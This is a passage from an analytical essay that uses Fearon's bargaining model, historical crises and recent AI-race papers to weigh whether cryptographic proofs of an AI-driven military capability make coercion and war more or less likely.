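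| What the threatener does | True chance of winning | Most the target concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the capability secret | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Proves it in a way that changes nothing else | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Proves it but hides the method | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.85 |
| Shows everything, so the target can prepare | 0.65 | 0.70 |

A real cryptographic proof belongs in the third row, because the target can start looking for a defence once it knows what the threatener can do. Let f be the fraction of the full countermeasure that it can manage with only this knowledge. It then concedes up to

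0.85 − 0.15f

If the target, without seeing the method, can do a third of what it could have done with it (f = 1/3), the limit is 0.80. The fraction f may be close to zero for a cipher that is hard to replace, and close to one for a flaw in a named program that AI systems can search quickly. In the second case, the cryptography gains the threatener almost nothing over showing the flaw openly. If the target could prepare so well that the threatener's chance of winning fell below 0.5, the threatener would have got better terms by keeping quiet.

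The threatener can also attack without warning. Suppose it too would lose 0.05 by fighting. A surprise attack is then worth 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 to it on average, so it would rather attack than bargain without revealing anything (0.55) or after revealing everything (0.70). But if a proof that hides the method leaves it with more than a 0.70 chance of winning, the target will concede more than 0.75, and both sides can do better than war. In this example, such a proof could prevent a war that neither silence nor ordinary evidence would.

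The model leaves out a good deal. The target may concede less than it could, and the threatener may not know how well the target can prepare until after giving the proof. The model also assumes that the target expects the threatener to fight if refused.

### Willingness to carry out the threat

In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". German leaders knew that Russia had an army but doubted that it would fight, and a proof of capability would not have settled that doubt.

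The same doubt can defeat a threat in the bargaining example. Suppose the threatener already holds 0.40 of the territory. If war would cost it 0.05, fighting is worth 0.75, so it gains by fighting. If war would cost it 0.45, for example because its own cities would suffer, fighting is worth only 0.35. The target can then refuse every demand, even if it is fully convinced it would probably lose a war.

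Fearon argues that a signal of willingness must involve a burden or risk that a less determined state wouldn't want to take on. A state can, for example, move troops, sign an alliance or make a public promise that its leaders would be punished for breaking. A proof of capability doesn't meet this requirement, because a state that has the capability can produce the proof whether or not it means to attack.

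The proof warns the target to prepare. A state that expects to use the capability loses the most from this warning, while one that would never dare to attack loses little when the target repairs the flaw. A suspicious target might therefore take the proof as a sign that the threatener would rather talk than fight.

Cryptography could help in a limited way by enforcing a penalty for backing down. The threatener could lock up money in a smart contract that gives it away if they back down. But someone would have to report to the contract whether the threatener had backed down, and the sum would have to be large compared with the cost of a war.

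*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions the possibility that advanced AI will let countries make binding commitments, which could help with both cooperation and coercion. A state might hand the decision to attack to an AI system and prove how that system would respond if the target refused its demands. But the proof would cover only the program the state had committed to, so the target couldn't check that this program controlled the weapons or that nobody could switch it off.

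### A promise to stop

A threat to close the ports unless the rival lifts its blockade includes a promise to leave them open if it does. The rival has little reason to comply if it expects an attack or further demands either way.

The threatener could use commitments to make part of this promise checkable. It seals its reports on 12 flaws before the negotiation and gives the target a proof that the flaws are real. After the target complies, the threatener opens the reports and the target repairs the flaws. The commitments stop the threatener from substituting 12 harmless flaws at the end, but they can't show that it knows of no other flaws.

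An AI lead makes this worse because a state that can find new flaws every week gives up very little when it hands over the ones it has already found. The same ability lets it make a threat that survives repairs. If it proves this ability with a challenge test, the target learns both that the threat will last and that the promise is worth little.

In the two-round bargaining model of *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs, 2024), a much stronger state may prefer to crush its opponent now to avoid having to make concessions later. A proof of overwhelming strength could therefore also backfire by making the target doubt that any concession would satisfy the threatener.

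Yoder distinguishes coercion from reassurance. A state that wants to reassure a rival tries to show that their goals are compatible, while one that wants better terms has reason to exaggerate how far apart those goals are. A state making a threat has to do both, because it must seem willing to attack if the target refuses and content to stop if the target complies.

Recent work on AI has focused on reassurance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a country that may soon have AI powerful enough to overpower its rivals could convince them that it won't. It suggests that the country may not have to remove every doubt, because making a rival somewhat more confident may be enough to stop it from starting a war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive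 war. A proof of capability offers neither restraint nor assurance, and a state that uses one to make demands will make its later promises of restraint harder to believe.

### Whether the right people believe it

A head of government can't check a zero-knowledge proof personally, so advisers have to explain what the statement means, whether the checking program is sound and how far the result applies to a real war. They may reasonably disagree about the last point. Sceptics can also cite Trail of Bits' forgery as a valid proof that was misleading.

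Holmes quotes Henry Kissinger's description of deterrence as the product of capability, will, and the opponent's belief in both, so there is no deterrence if any of the three is zero. Impressions can matter more than technical quality. Soviet warships looked formidable with their missiles and antennae on deck, while American ships that were better in battle kept their missiles out of sight. A missile parade may affect more of the people who influence a government than a proof that only a few cryptographers can follow.

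The threatener can convince the target more easily with a simple test of the kind Yung proposed, such as breaking keys that the target's own experts have just generated. Such a test is easier to explain to a minister than a published proof, because nobody has to trust the prover's program.

But the threatener can't tell whether the target is convinced. The incentive to misrepresent that Fearon describes applies to the target too, which may believe the proof but claim not to, in the hope of better terms. If the threatener then attacks to remove the doubt it thinks the target has, the proof has failed to prevent a war even though it convinced the target.

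A public test makes it harder for the target to pretend to doubt the capability, because its allies and voters can see the result. It may also make concessions harder, since a government that has visibly given in to one threat may expect others. Fearon notes that states sometimes fight costly wars to avoid a reputation for giving in.

### Time to use the advantage

A state that reveals a capability during a crisis has to gain something lasting from doing so. Long warns that the rival may back down, fix the weakness that the capability exploits, and reopen the dispute two years later. The state would then have used up the capability and gained only two years.

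Some gains are easier to reverse than others. A rival that lifts its blockade because of a threat to its ports can send its ships back as soon as it has repaired the software, but a rival that hands over an island may have to go to war to get it back. The threatener therefore gets more from a temporary advantage if it can demand something permanent, but a rival that knows the advantage is temporary has a strong reason to stall.

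Hiding the method cryptographically may give the threatener more time, but it would have to set its deadline before knowing how long its lead would last. Google's quantum circuits stayed ahead of published ones for nine weeks after the company's announcement.

Mahnken suggests that a state should be more willing to reveal a capability if it can quickly take the next step. A challenge test could show that a state finds new flaws faster than its rival repairs old ones. But the rival may be improving its own AI or stealing the threatening state's. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who think espionage could make any advantage in AI short-lived.

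The rival may also start a crash programme. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. It did so without a cryptographic proof that China was ahead. A state that proved it had a large lead would give supporters of such a programme in rival countries a much stronger argument.

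### Attacking before it is too late

Fearon's paper also explains how believing what it has learned about a rival might lead a state to attack. Suppose two states share a yearly income from the disputed territory, and each values next year's income at 90% of this year's. Receiving all of the income forever is then worth ten years' income. The threatener has a 50% chance of winning a war this year but will have an 80% chance from next year, when its new AI system is ready. A war would cost the target half a year's income, or 5% of the total.

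- If the target attacks now, it expects half of the ten years' income minus the cost of the war, or 4.5 years' income.
- If it waits, the threatener might let it have all of this year's income but would then demand 85% every year. The target would get 1 + 9 × 0.15 = 2.35 years' income.

The target does better by attacking. Fearon points out that this is true even if the target doesn't expect a future attack, because the peace it would have to accept is bad enough. If the threatener could commit to taking no more than 55% each year, the target would get as much from peace as from war. But nobody can hold the threatener to that promise once it is stronger.

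A proof could give the target a reason to attack now. A target that expects the threatener's chance of winning to stay at 50% has no such reason. But if the threatener proves that it has a powerful system it can't yet use, the target learns that it will soon be weaker and that it still has time to act. Proving a capability that already works is less dangerous in this respect, because the target would be starting a war it expects to lose.

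The exception is a capability that the target can destroy. Suppose the threatener would win with probability 0.8 if it struck first but only 0.4 if the target first destroyed its data centres. With a cost of war of 0.05 for each side, the threatener needs at least 0.75 of the territory to refrain from attacking, and the target will give up at most 0.45. No settlement can hold. In Fearon's model, this happens whenever

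p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B

where p_f and p_s are the threatener's chances of winning if it strikes first or second, and c_A and c_B are the costs of war to the two sides. If each side expected war to cost 0.25, the gap of 0.4 would be smaller than the combined cost of 0.5, and some settlements would hold again. Fearon doubts that such advantages often cause war by themselves, but they leave less room for agreement. The prospect of nuclear retaliation makes war far more costly, unless AI threatens the weapons that a state would use to retaliate.

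Rendall and colleagues report that several writers on AI fear it could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles or make a missile defence that lets nothing through. They also report that Fearon, a contributor to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), thinks countermeasures could defeat these methods even if a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, devised them. But they add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quicker to attack in a crisis. A partial proof could increase that fear. For example, if a state proved that it could locate some of its rival's submarines, the rival might imagine that the state could locate them all.

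*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a 2025 essay, applies Fearon's argument to AI. Satellite images can show roughly how big a data centre is but not what its AI can do, so rivals may disagree about their relative strength. The essay argues that broken promises are the greater danger. It estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which alone develops superintelligence would gain an advantage that other countries couldn't meaningfully resist. Those countries might then prefer war to relying on its goodwill. The essay argues that openness about AI capabilities would probably reduce the risk of war on balance, although a country that learns more about its rival's AI may become more frightened.

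*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) mentions a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the states that had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. Players don't suffer the consequences of a war, so the result is weak evidence about real governments, but it does show that people playing a losing state can find an attack reasonable. The paper also suggests that a rival that can't spy on an AI project may use force against it instead. A state that combined tight security with a convincing proof would alert its rival to the danger and leave it fewer peaceful ways to respond.

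### Fewer mistaken wars or more coercion?

Secrecy came close to causing a nuclear war in October 1962. American ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain prepared to fire it, but another officer persuaded him not to. In a 2021 paper for the US Air Force's CSDS, a centre for the study of deterrence, John LaMonica gives this as an example of a weapon too secret to deter anyone. A believable message that some Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes might have made the Americans more careful.

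The Soviet Union wouldn't have needed to reveal which submarines carried the torpedoes. LaMonica describes research by Vicki Bier and colleagues, who found that partial secrecy can deter better than either full disclosure or complete secrecy. A defender can reveal the general strength of its defences without showing where the gaps are. Cryptographic proofs are well suited to this kind of partial disclosure. LaMonica also reports that the political scientist Anne Sartori often finds in game-theoretic models that disclosure deters best, but that her models don't include how disclosure helps an enemy counter the weapon.

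In the bargaining example, a proof prevented a war because the threatener would otherwise have attacked. If the threatener's losses from war were 0.30 and everything else stayed the same, fighting would be worth only 0.50 to it. It would then accept the 0.55 that the target offers when unaware of the capability, so there would be no war even without a proof. A proof that changed nothing else would let the threatener demand up to 0.85. The target could then lose another 0.30 of the territory, and the risk of war would be no lower.

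Proofs may also put pressure on states that don't use them. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) analyses a game in which an AI system knows whether a defender is strong and can reveal this verifiably to an attacker. When the defender is strong, the AI has a strong incentive to reveal it, because this deters the attacker. The attacker can therefore treat silence as a sign of weakness. Without the AI, weak defenders might have been safe because the attacker couldn't tell them from strong ones.

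The same reasoning could apply between states if proofs of capability became routine. A weak state could no longer protect itself by bluffing, and its neighbours might ask why it offers no proof. But a strong state may also stay silent, either to save its capability for a war or to hide it from a third country. The more credible those reasons are, the less anyone can conclude from silence.

A proof is most likely to prevent war when a state uses it to defend what it already has. Such a state only has to convince an attacker that an attack would fail or bring too much harm, and the attacker can avoid that harm by doing nothing. A state that demands a change has to persuade its rival to give something up and to trust that it won't be asked for more. The same proof of an AI lead could support either kind of threat, so the rival can't tell from the cryptography whether the prover wants to be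 left alone or is about to make a demand.
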